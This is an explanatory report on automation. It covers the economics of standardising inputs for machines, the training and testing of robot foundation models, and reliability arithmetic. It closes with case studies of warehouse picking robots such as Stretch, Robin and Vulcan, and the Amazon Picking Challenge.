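The most common type of parts feeder is the vibratory bowl feeder. A worker tips screws or caps into a bowl, and vibration moves them up a spiral track around the inside wall. Ledges and cut-outs along the track knock any part that is lying the wrong way back into the bowl, where it starts again. Every part that reaches the top faces the same way, and the feeder does this without a camera or any computing.

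The rejections take time. If a part can lie in four equally likely positions and the track lets only one through, the feeder has to move 240 parts a minute up to the ledge to deliver 60. If a designer makes the part's two ends identical, so that two of the four positions work, the feeder needs to move only 120. When a part can't be symmetrical, making the asymmetry larger often helps, because a ledge can catch a large tab more easily than a tiny notch.

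Engineers call this approach design for assembly. Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst turned it into a systematic method in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The designer first asks whether each part needs to exist. A part should be separate if it has to move relative to its neighbours, must be made of a different material, or if the product couldn't otherwise be put together or taken apart. If none of these applies, the designer should try to merge it with another part, so that the assembly robot has fewer parts, such as screws, to handle.

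IBM designed the Proprinter, a printer launched in 1985, so that robots could build it. It had roughly 30 parts, compared with about 150 in a competing Epson model, and the parts snapped together instead of needing screws. The design was so simple that a person could assemble the printer by hand in a few minutes, which removed much of the reason for using robots. The redesign was still a success, but some of the savings from standardising came from the simpler design rather than from automation.

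To standardise inputs, the manufacturer has to spend time on design and money on tooling. A bowl feeder typically suits one part or a small family of similar parts, so a new shape may need a new bowl. Standardisation also reduces variety, mainly in small, short-lived products and in designs that use unusual parts. A customer making a repair may have to replace a large moulded piece because one small clip broke.

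### When standardising pays

These cases all involve a large initial cost and a small saving on each item afterwards. Dividing the initial cost by the saving per item gives the volume at which the savings cover the cost.

Suppose N items arrive each year and a worker can handle each one at cost w. A standardised system costs F a year, including equipment, redesign and upkeep. A share s of the items fit the system, which handles each at cost m. Workers handle the rest at cost w each.

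Cost without the machine = wN

Cost with the machine = F + smN + (1 − s)wN

The yearly saving is the difference between the two:

Saving = s(w − m)N − F

This is zero when N = F / (s(w − m)), which is the break-even volume.

In an invented example, a company spends $300,000 a year on a standardised line. The line handles 90% of items at 5 cents each, compared with 20 cents for a worker. It therefore saves an average of 0.9 × $0.15 = $0.135 per arriving item and breaks even at about 2.2 million items a year.

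The company could instead buy a flexible robot that needs little redesign and costs $60,000 a year. It handles 95% of items but is slower, so each one costs $0.12. The average saving is only 0.95 × $0.08 = $0.076 an item, but the robot breaks even at about 0.79 million items a year because its fixed cost is low.

| Items per year | Yearly saving, standardised line | Yearly saving, flexible robot |
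|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | −$232,500 | −$22,000 |
| 1 million | −$165,000 | $16,000 |
| 3 million | $105,000 | $168,000 |
| 6 million | $510,000 | $396,000 |

At 3 million items a year, both options make money, but the robot makes more. The standardised line becomes more profitable than the robot above about 4.1 million items a year, where its extra saving per item covers its extra fixed cost ($240,000 / ($0.135 − $0.076)). A company with half a million items a year should keep its workers.

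Sharing costs between sites can greatly reduce the number of items each site must handle to break even. If $200,000 of the $300,000 pays for design and programming that ten identical sites can share, the fixed cost at each site falls to $120,000. The line then breaks even at about 0.89 million items per site, close to the break-even point for the flexible robot. A small firm with one unusual product can't share its costs this way.

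The formula also leaves out some costs, such as separating the items that fit from the ones that don't. If that costs 2 cents for every item that arrives, the line's break-even volume rises from 2.2 million to 2.6 million. The redesign may also make the work easier for people, as it did with the Proprinter. If that lowers w from 20 cents to 10, a machine with the same costs needs about 6.7 million items to break even.

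Langlois argued that narrow machines, which he called "idiots-savants", would still make economic sense in the long run even if there were no limit to what AI could do. In the example, this depends on how cheap the flexible robot becomes. If its cost per item falls from 12 cents to 8, the standardised line becomes cheaper overall only after about 11.4 million items. If the robot's cost falls below about 5.8 cents, the line never becomes cheaper. Narrow machines will probably get cheaper too for work like making pins, but this is less obvious for work where most of the money goes on redesigning the site.

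### Agreement, variety and old buildings

Standards are hard to agree on, and some companies have reasons not to agree. The Australian National Maritime Museum gives the example of the New York Central Railroad, whose unusual containers helped stop its customers from sending freight by the rival Pennsylvania Railroad. A standard container would have removed that advantage. Missing standards can also hold back companies that want to automate. Sanneman and colleagues reported that a lack of design and security standards kept many European manufacturers from getting the full benefit of new technology or justifying the risk of buying it.

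A company can standardise its own operations without anyone else's agreement, though. McLean's first voyage and the bowl feeder both worked without an industry standard. Companies need to agree when items pass between them, and a large customer can help, as the Navy did. Reaching agreement remains a serious obstacle where there are thousands of small suppliers and no dominant buyer.

Customers may not want the standard product. If they pay d less for each standardised item, the saving becomes s(w − m − d)N − F. With the figures above, a 5-cent price drop raises the break-even volume from 2.2 to 3.3 million items, and with a 15-cent drop the line cannot break even at any volume.

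The size of d depends on which feature becomes uniform. Few people care about the length of the container that their television came in, so the shipping industry lost almost nothing by standardising it. Firm tomatoes are acceptable in ketchup, where cooking and seasoning hide many faults, but shoppers notice the difference in a salad, and growers still pick most fresh tomatoes by hand. The best features to standardise are those that the machine has to deal with and the customer never notices. Sometimes, though, the feature that the machine has to deal with is also what the customer is paying for, as with the fit of a made-to-measure suit.

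Homes and old buildings are the hardest places to adapt for robots. McFassel and Shell describe a care home where robots have to travel over carpet, which takes more energy than a smooth floor and makes their turns less accurate. Stick-on runners would solve both problems, but residents could trip over them, and the runners can't cross doorways or hallways, so the robots would still have to travel over some carpet. Changes can also create new problems for the robots. In another of their examples, underground pipes interfere with the compass a hotel robot uses to find its position. A central beacon would avoid this interference but fail wherever the robot lost its line of sight.

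McFassel and Shell propose calculating how many robots must share a change before it pays for itself. Suppose the runners cost $2,000 a year and save each robot $500 worth of time. The care home would then need four robots to break even, before counting the risk of a fall. Roads were worth paving because so many vehicles use them. A private house will usually have one robot at most, and that robot may do each task only once or twice a day, so a change there is harder to justify.

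People can still make small changes easily. Owners of robot vacuum cleaners pick cables up off the floor before starting them. A household can also send the work to a place that suits machines, as hotels do when they send their sheets to a laundry with industrial folding equipment. New buildings are easier to adapt for robots than old ones, since hard floors and level doorways add little to the cost if the architect plans them from the start. These features also help people in wheelchairs. But buildings last a long time, and in rich countries most of the homes people will live in over the next few decades already exist.

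## How robots learn to cope with variation

Nobody is going to rebuild most homes and small workplaces for robots, so robots that work there have to cope with the variation they find. Engineers used to tackle this one kind of object at a time. Tedrake's *TRI Taking on the Hard Problems in Manipulation Research* describes an older robot at the Toyota Research Institute that loaded a dishwasher. It recognised mugs, plates and cutlery, and put anything else in a discard bin. Every night the team tested it in simulated sinks with randomly shaped mugs, which gave them new failures to fix each morning. The failures became rarer but harder to find. Tedrake gives the example of a mug painted by a child at an art studio, which the robot would throw away if it didn't recognise it as a mug.

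Developers now mostly start with a robot foundation model, which learns from recordings of many tasks, and adapt it to the task they need. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to output robot movements directly.

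### From images and instructions to movement

A well-documented recent example is π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues started from Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Gemma had already learned from images and text, so it could connect the word "kettle" with pictures of kettles, but it had not learned how to turn a wrist joint to lift one.

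Robots have to learn to cope with variation largely from recordings of robots. An operator steers the arms through a task by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. Ai and colleagues used recordings from many types of robot, in laboratories and in homes. They added first-person videos of people working with their hands, and recordings of robots attempting tasks on their own, including failed attempts.

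The model learns from these recordings to predict movements. It takes in images from up to four cameras, a few earlier frames from each, the joint positions and an instruction. It outputs 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new prediction based on newer images, so it can adjust two or three times a second, for example if a cup has slipped.

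In symbols, training searches for the parameters θ that maximise the average of

log π_θ(a | o, C),

where a is the short sequence of movements in a recording, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the instruction and any other context. The recorded movements should become as probable as possible, given what the cameras showed at the time.

A robot can often do a task with more than one good movement. An operator might pass a vase on the left in one recording and on the right in another, and a model that averaged the two would drive the arm into the vase. π0.7 reduces this problem with a separate 860-million-parameter part that starts from random numbers and turns them into a movement over five steps. Depending on the random numbers, the arm can take either route.

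An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" leaves out nearly everything the robot has to do. A higher-level model or a person can break it into smaller instructions, such as "open the fridge door". Even that doesn't specify how to hold the handle, so an image generator can add a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

Ai and colleagues also label recordings by speed, quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. This lets them train on bad recordings without teaching the robot to work badly. In one test, the model with labels kept improving as they added lower-quality recordings, while a version without labels could get worse. Bad recordings help the robot cope with variation because they include situations that flawless demonstrations never do, such as having just dropped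 something.

Google DeepMind also separates planning from movement. Its *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a reasoning model and an action model that work together, plus a lighter action model that runs on the robot itself. The reasoning model writes a plan and the action model turns it into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) points out that the planning has to be quick as well as correct, because the world can change before the robot finishes.

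All the arms in π0.7's tests had simple two-jawed grippers. DeepMind's action model can also control a five-fingered hand with 22 degrees of freedom, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the system can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours, but that DeepMind's own figures show it is still slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks.

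### Adapting the model to one task

A company that wants a robot to do one job usually fine-tunes a foundation model, which means training it further on recordings of that job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which developers record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. The failures depend on the job, and might involve an inside-out garment or an ingredient that won't stay in a scoop, but developers fix them in much the same way. Each successful round slightly widens the range of situations the robot can handle.

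In October 2026 the company began offering this as an online service. Almond, a robot maker, spent four days improving a model until its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Another company, Actor, has a wheel loader in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody inside the loader. The company selling the service picked these examples to advertise it. They show that the models can do useful work after fairly little adaptation, but not how often the models fail. Some early users had trouble with their network connections.

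A robot that copies demonstrations also tends to be limited by the speed and skill of the people who recorded them. In reinforcement learning, the robot instead attempts the task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Physical Intelligence used this method in November 2025 to make an earlier model, π*0.6, faster and more reliable. In March 2026 it published a variant for precise tasks that needs only a few hours of data.

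This practice produced a specialist model for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that π0.7, a single model trained on the specialists' attempts, made espresso, built boxes and folded laundry about as successfully as the specialists, and sometimes faster. A business with ten tasks might therefore be able to use one model for all of them, but somebody would still have to train a specialist for each task first.

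### Tests with new objects, places and tasks

A robot that does well in familiar conditions may fail when something changes. Testing transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that weren't in the training data, takes a lot of resources. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that testers need robots or large simulations, and have to put everything back after each attempt with a real robot. It also describes a public comparison in which volunteers judged pairs of models, but some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

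In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's team (TRI LBM Team, 2025) compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch on one task each. The team pretrained the first group on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 of the institute's own tasks, then fine-tuned them for particular tasks. It ran 1,800 real trials in random order, and the testers did not know which model was controlling the robot. Rivière and Denain, who reviewed the state of robotics for Epoch AI, put the number of simulated trials at 47,000.

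Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned models did better than the single-task models, and pretraining helped more when the team changed the conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned models were better by a statistically clear margin on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under the original conditions and on 10 of 16 under altered conditions. They also needed only a fraction of the data to learn a new task.

Statistically clear differences are hard to detect with real robots. The team ran 50 real trials per task for each model under each set of conditions. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/50)), so quite large differences can go undetected. The team also deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%. The results are good evidence of which training method works better, but not of how often a robot would succeed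 in a real workplace.

Pretrained models did less well without fine-tuning. They roughly matched the single-task models in simulation and often did worse on real robots, perhaps partly because of a data-processing error that the team found afterwards. Fine-tuned models could also do poorly. One simulated robot turning a cup upside down succeeded only a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 trials it never left its starting position.

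When a robot moves to a new home, both the layout and the objects change. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, learned to tidy rooms from recordings made in about 104 homes. According to Rivière and Denain, it performed almost as well in homes outside its training data as a model trained on those test homes. Training in enough different homes could therefore largely make up for not training in the home where the robot is used. The robot still often needed more than one try.

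Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. In one test with a new robot, it folded T-shirts using a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as experienced human operators who were folding T-shirts with those arms for the first time.

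It can be hard to tell whether a task is new to a robot. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The robot managed part of it alone and did much better when a person gave it spoken steps. The company then used those steps to train a higher-level model, which let the robot work without the coach. But when the company searched its training data, it found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related data from outside sources. The robot was probably combining familiar movements in a new way, which is still useful to anyone who would otherwise have to record hundreds of demonstrations.

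A striking result came in August 2026 from Generalist, a company that trains control models for different types of robot. According to Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, the company's GEN-1.5 model can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without any further training. In another test, researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana, and the robot used the banana to sweep. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl.

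If learning from one demonstration works widely, a worker could show a robot a new job in less time than it takes to describe it. Ted Xiao, who worked on DeepMind's robot models, called this a "holy grail" of robotics. Generalist itself likens it to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, which seems right, since a few seconds aren't enough to teach grasping from scratch. The method therefore depends on broad pretraining, and a few striking examples aren't enough to establish how often it succeeds.

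### Where robots stood in February 2026

Developers usually choose their own tests, but Rivière and Denain selected 14 tasks and looked for the best robot for each, whatever its shape. They chose tasks that mattered economically, required skills useful for other work, and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. They assessed reliability, speed, cost and transfer for each task and assigned it one of five levels of maturity.

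| Level | Evidence required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | Handling parcels on a conveyor, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
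| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and meet safety and quality standards | Picking varied warehouse items, underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot level, compared with only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can navigate despite small errors. It can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The exception among the handling tasks was warehouse picking, where the owner can design the site around the robot.

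They concluded that transfer was the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations showed a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. They were less worried about speed because robots, though typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, could work 20 hours a day. Those long hours only partly offset the slower speed. At a third of human speed, 20 hours of robot work equals about 6.7 human hours, most of a shift, but at a tenth it equals only two.

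The evidence behind the ratings is uneven. Many demonstrations came from the companies that made the robots, and the reviewers inferred from years of continued use by organisations that underwater robots were well over 99% reliable. The review also predates π0.7, Gemini Robotics 2 and GEN-1.5, so some of the lower ratings may be out of date, though probably not all of them, since loading an air fryer is much simpler than cooking a meal.

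*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a much worse figure from Stanford's AI Index, a failure rate of roughly 88% for robots on household tasks. This needn't contradict π0.7's results, because a failure rate for housework depends heavily on which chores the testers include and what they count as finished.

### The arithmetic of reliability

A 99% success rate can still be too low. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that picking robots in warehouses were over 99% reliable, possibly 99.9%. At 600 operations an hour, a robot that is 99% reliable fails every 10 minutes on average, compared with every 100 minutes for one that is 99.9% reliable.

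The success rate also affects how many robots one person can look after. Suppose each robot makes 600 attempts an hour and each failure takes a person two minutes to fix. At a 99% success rate, each robot needs 12 minutes of help an hour, so one person can keep up with five robots at most. At 99.9%, each robot needs 1.2 minutes and the limit is 50. The practical numbers would be lower, because two robots sometimes fail at once.

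Errors accumulate over a long task. If a robot succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it will complete a job with 20 independent steps about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To complete the job 99% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.95% of the time.

Recovery can make up much of the difference. Let p be the chance that a step works and d the chance that the robot detects a failure and can try again once. The step then succeeds with probability

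p + (1 − p)dp.

If each step succeeds 98% of the time and the robot detects and retries half of its failures, the 20-step job succeeds about 81% of the time, compared with 67% without retries. If the robot can detect and retry every failure, that rises to about 99%. Developers may therefore gain more by teaching a robot to detect and correct its mistakes than by making each movement slightly better.

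Some mistakes can't be corrected. Tedrake considers a home robot that breaks a dish once a week. In a household that washes 40 dishes a day, it would handle more than 99.6% of them safely, but the family would probably still get rid of it.

### Will more data be enough?

Developers have reason to think that more data will help. According to Li Yuan, Generalist found in November 2025 that more recordings, larger models and more computing power improved performance across a set of tasks. In April 2026, its GEN-1 model, trained on over 500,000 hours of data, averaged 99% on several simple tasks, up from 64% for the previous generation. The added data may not explain all of the improvement, because a new generation of a model can differ in other ways too.

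Ai and colleagues isolated the effect of variety more carefully. They trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of the data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the version that lost the varied fifth did much worse on new short tasks. Data from many different jobs may therefore help with transfer more than the same number of hours from a single job.

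Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robotics has a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist's 500,000 hours come to about 57 years, less than a thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

The comparison is rough because an hour of reading and an hour of handling objects contain different information, and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs. Robot foundation models also get part of their knowledge from the internet. Goldberg's remedy was to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while they work. Physical Intelligence's service follows part of this plan, since customers' failures guide what they record next, but the company supplies learned control from the start.

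Rivière and Denain describe a less encouraging result from an earlier DeepMind project, in which a robot learned to lace shoes. With 2,000 demonstrations, it succeeded 70% of the time in an easy version of the task. In a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time with 3,000 demonstrations, so the extra demonstrations did not make up for the added variation.

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, objected to relying on video to train robots because it doesn't record touch. He pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match. If Brooks is right, collecting more video wouldn't provide the information that delicate work requires.

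Physical Intelligence's robots have since turned a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. The man who devised a set of challenges for household robots had expected both tasks to require force sensing, and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* quotes him as saying that he had "wildly underestimated" what this approach could do.

But a robot that has done a task once may not do it reliably. Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of around 52% across these challenges. They also suspect that the company had trained the robot on the particular locks it opened, because the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole.

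Cameras can replace touch when contact causes a visible change, such as peanut butter spreading across bread. They help less when the gripper hides the change or the change comes too late, as when a glass cracks. Developers could add touch sensors, but their existing recordings would lack touch readings, so they would start with much less data that includes touch. The best evidence against Brooks would be a camera-only robot that handled unfamiliar fragile objects successfully well over 99% of the time.

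### What general language models add

Robot foundation models often contain a language model. Developers can also connect a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, to a robot without giving the model any robot training. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this for Anthropic on simulated arms and legged robots and on a real robot dog.

The results depended heavily on how much of the movement other software handled. When the language models had to direct a robot arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None of them got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. The testers even paused the simulation while the models computed. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models could make only one every few seconds.

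The language models did far better when they supervised a pretrained action model that moved the arm, accepting or rejecting its proposed movements. On average, adding a supervisor still made the action model perform slightly or much worse, depending on the language model. But the strongest supervisors helped with tasks that the action model couldn't do alone. An employer might therefore want to use the language model only in unusual situations and leave ordinary ones to the action model.

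Language models are already very good at writing the software that connects a robot to its sensors and controls. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had to program a robot dog to find and retrieve a beach ball. It took less than 10 minutes to complete the four tasks that two human teams had finished the year before. The team with help from an older Claude model had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. Faster programming could make robots worthwhile for smaller firms, where integration often costs too much. However, Claude still couldn't get the dog to push the ball home accurately. The human teams' programs had failed at this too, although people could do it by steering the dog themselves.

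Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about physical skill from such results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which Malik questions whether picking up and placing objects is good evidence of dexterity, while Isola and Fu emphasise what a model can do with existing controllers and tools. Yang and colleagues tested newer models on 84 simulated tasks, including handling objects, driving and flying. OpenAI's Astra did better on spatial tasks and tasks with constrained contact, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better on tasks where balance or timing mattered.

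The models wrote sophisticated programs to find objects and calculate movements, but often failed to finish the task. Sometimes the arm reached the right position after losing the object. In other runs, the model stopped early because it wrongly judged the task complete. That mistake would be especially troublesome in a workplace, because the robot wouldn't call for help and a person might not find the unfinished work until much later.

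## Box picking, from identical cartons to mixed goods

Warehouse picking was the only handling task that Rivière and Denain found in full commercial use, but "picking" covers tasks that differ greatly in openness. A robot that stacks identical cartons meets almost no variation, whereas one that takes a particular toy from a packed fabric shelf may find it wedged behind a jumper, and may never have handled either item before.

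### Cartons on pallets and in trucks

Stacking identical cartons has been a closed task for decades. A conveyor stops each carton in the same place, and the arm sets it down at the next position in a stored pattern. If the factory changes the carton, someone loads a different pattern.

Unstacking a mixed pallet is more open, because the cartons differ in size and weight and may have shifted on the way. The robot usually finds them with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its picture, often by comparing the views from two lenses. Software then looks for flat surfaces and the gaps between them. Two cartons standing tightly together can look like one large carton, so the arm may grip across the join. The robot can at least start at the top and take whichever carton is easiest. Building a mixed pallet allows less freedom, because the robot has to find a stable place for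 a particular carton and shouldn't put tins on top of crisps.

Boxes in a truck form a wall that can lean or collapse, and the robot has to work in a narrow, dark space. According to ChannelNews' *DHL Rolls Out Robot That Can Unload Trucks Twice as Fast*, loading and unloading have been slow to automate because packages vary in size, weight and arrangement.

The best-known robot for this job is Stretch, from the American company Boston Dynamics. It has a wheeled base, its own lights, and an arm with a vacuum gripper that lifts boxes of up to 50 pounds (23 kg) onto a conveyor. The arm has seven joints, one more than it needs, so it can bend around obstructions, as an interviewee explains in Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL*.

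Boston Dynamics (2026) gives a speed of 600 to 800 cases an hour for Stretch, which can now take several boxes in one swing. One robot at a site in Columbus, Ohio, unloads around 580 an hour, almost twice the rate of a person, according to a press report quoted by Human Progress. But in Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*, a manager at the logistics company DHL says that a person may be faster for the first hour and then tires. All of these figures come from the maker or its customer, and none of them measures how often somebody has to step in.

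DHL began working with Boston Dynamics in 2018 and had ten Stretch robots unloading cases in June 2025. According to Automated Warehouse's *DHL buying 1,000+ Stretch robots from Boston Dynamics*, it plans to add more than 1,000 by 2030 and also wants to use them to pick cases for orders. Robotic truck loading is less advanced. FedEx was still testing it with Dexterity, another robot maker, when DHL was already using Stretch for unloading.

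### Amazon's picking competitions

Single products are harder to pick than cartons because there are so many kinds, and few have the flat, stiff sides of a box. Amazon ran a public competition on the problem from 2015 to 2017. In the first year, each robot had 20 minutes to move 12 listed products from a shelf to a tote, a plastic storage box. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance. According to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016), a robot earned 10 points for a product that was alone in its compartment and 20 for one that shared it with at least two others, with small bonuses for difficult products. It lost 12 points for removing a wrong product.

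| Year | Task | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pick 12 products from a shelf | RBO (Technische Universität Berlin) | 10 right, 1 wrong; 148 of 190 points |
| 2016 | Pick 12 products from a fuller shelf | Team Delft | 9 picked; 105 of 185 points |
| 2016 | Stow 12 products in the shelf | Team Delft | 11 stowed; 214 of 246 points |
| 2017 | Stow 16 products, then pick 10 | Team ACRV (Australia) | 14 stowed, 9 picked; 272 points |

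Most teams did far worse than the winners. In 2015, 26 teams picked 36 correct products between them, and about half of the teams scored nothing. Correll and colleagues put the best robot at about 30 picks an hour, compared with about 400 for a person. Some of the rubber ducks came in plastic bags, and this small difference greatly affected whether the robots could recognise them.

Team Delft's results in 2016 show why taking products out of a shelf is harder than putting them in. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016), in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, explain that the products to stow lay in an open tote, so the robot could start with the ones on top and push each into the shelf without looking. When picking, the robot needed particular products, and others were often in the way. The software also treated nearly all contact as a collision to avoid,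 which ruled out many grasps that a person would manage by nudging something aside.

In 2017 Amazon made the products harder to recognise by revealing half of them only 45 minutes before each run. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes how the winning robot took seven photographs of each new product and trained on them for about half an hour. Amazon also let the teams design their own storage that year, so the 2017 result reflects an easier workplace as well as a better robot. The winning team replaced the shelf with two open boxes that the robot could reach into from above, and made them red like Amazon's totes so that the same vision software would work for both.

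### Suction, grasp scores and second attempts

Suction did well in these competitions. Eight of the 13 teams that scored any points in 2015 used it, including the winner. A pump draws air out of a soft cup pressed against the object, and the higher pressure outside holds the two together. The greatest force the cup can exert is

F = Δp × A,

where Δp is the difference in pressure and A is the area of the cup. Cartman's cup was 40 mm across. With a difference of half an atmosphere, it could in theory hold about 6 kg, though leaks and fast movements reduce that. A cup needs only one exposed surface, whereas a two-fingered gripper needs room on both sides. Gloves and other porous objects let the air through, so Cartman carried a gripper as well.

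To decide where to grip, the software generates many possible grasps and scores each one. Team Delft wrote its scoring rules by hand and favoured points near an object's centre of mass. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017), from Ken Goldberg's laboratory at Berkeley, describes a system that learned the scores from examples. The researchers placed thousands of 3D models on a virtual table and calculated which grasps would hold, which gave them a dataset of 6.7 million examples. A neural network trained on these to estimate

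P(success | depth image, grasp),

so that the robot could use the grasp with the highest estimate. It planned a grasp in 0.8 seconds and succeeded 93% of the time on eight known objects with deliberately awkward shapes. In a test with 40 unfamiliar household objects, 68 of the 69 grasps that the network rated as robust worked. That doesn't mean the robot could pick up 99% of objects, because the figure leaves out grasps that the network rated poorly. The objects also lay by themselves, whereas in a full bin they cover one another.

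Cartman's software switched to methods that relied less on depth when black or shiny surfaces spoiled the depth camera's readings. *Pickalo* (2026) deals with hidden parts in factory bins by mounting the camera on the robot's wrist and combining views from several sides.

Suction also makes it easy to detect a miss and try again, because the pressure in the cup shows whether it is holding anything. Team Delft's robot returned to missed items later. Cartman's software skipped any item the robot had failed to pick three times in a row, unless nothing else was left.

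Amazon's Robin uses all of these methods to lift parcels off a conveyor with eight suction cups. Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, compared a learned score with rules that favoured parcels high in the pile and grasps that used many cups. According to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Amazon's papers, the best set of rules succeeded 92.28% of the time and the learned score 93.73%, with about 1.16 million attempts each. This gain of 1.45 percentage points removed nearly a fifth of the failures.

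Humanoid robots have begun to sort parcels too. Rivière and Denain describe an uncut, hour-long video in which a robot from the American company Figure turned parcels to expose their barcodes and spread out plastic packages so that a scanner could read them. Figure claimed 95% accuracy, but the robot was about four times slower than an average worker, and Rivière and Denain knew of no real deployment. The 95% can't be compared directly with Robin's 93.73%, because Robin's rate counts single grasps at full production speed, while Figure's robot often had time to recover from its mistakes.

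Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 totes in paid work for the logistics company GXO, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, but the totes are uniform. According to SpaceDaily, Amazon's chief roboticist, Tye Brady, told AFP in November 2025 that humanoids were "a bit of doing technology for technology's sake". He argued that designers should start with the job and choose the robot's shape to suit it.

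### Vulcan and the crowded shelf

Vulcan, Amazon's robot for stowing and picking products, is a good example of Brady's approach. It works with tall fabric shelves whose compartments each hold a mixture of goods, and elastic bands across the front hold the goods in. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports that one warehouse can hold more than a million different products, and that people do this kind of stowing more than 14 billion times a year.

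Before Vulcan stows anything, a person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor that takes it to one of 32 slots beside the robot. When a shelf arrives, cameras photograph it, and software trained to see through the bands estimates how much room each compartment has or could have. The software then matches an item to a compartment. One machine turns the item the right way round and another pulls the bands aside. The main arm holds the item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, and can extend a metal plank to push other goods aside before the belts feed the item in. Amazon compares the tool to "a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener". Force sensors measure how hard the plank is pushing and show whether it has made enough space.

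Hudson and colleagues had people check the outcome of 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Into free space | After pushing goods aside | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Failed, with the item still in the gripper | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Dropped, damaged or otherwise faulty | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Pushing goods aside is also slower. Based on the average times for each outcome, the arm spends about 12 seconds per item it successfully stows in free space and about 23 seconds per item when it has to make room. The software therefore fills the free space first. But sending a shelf away takes about six seconds, so it can be worth fitting in another item before the shelf leaves.

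In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Amazon designed the system to handle 80% of the items in the warehouse. Value the Markets' *Amazon Launches Vulcan*, a less direct source, puts the share at around 75% and gives a weight limit of about 8 pounds (3.6 kg).

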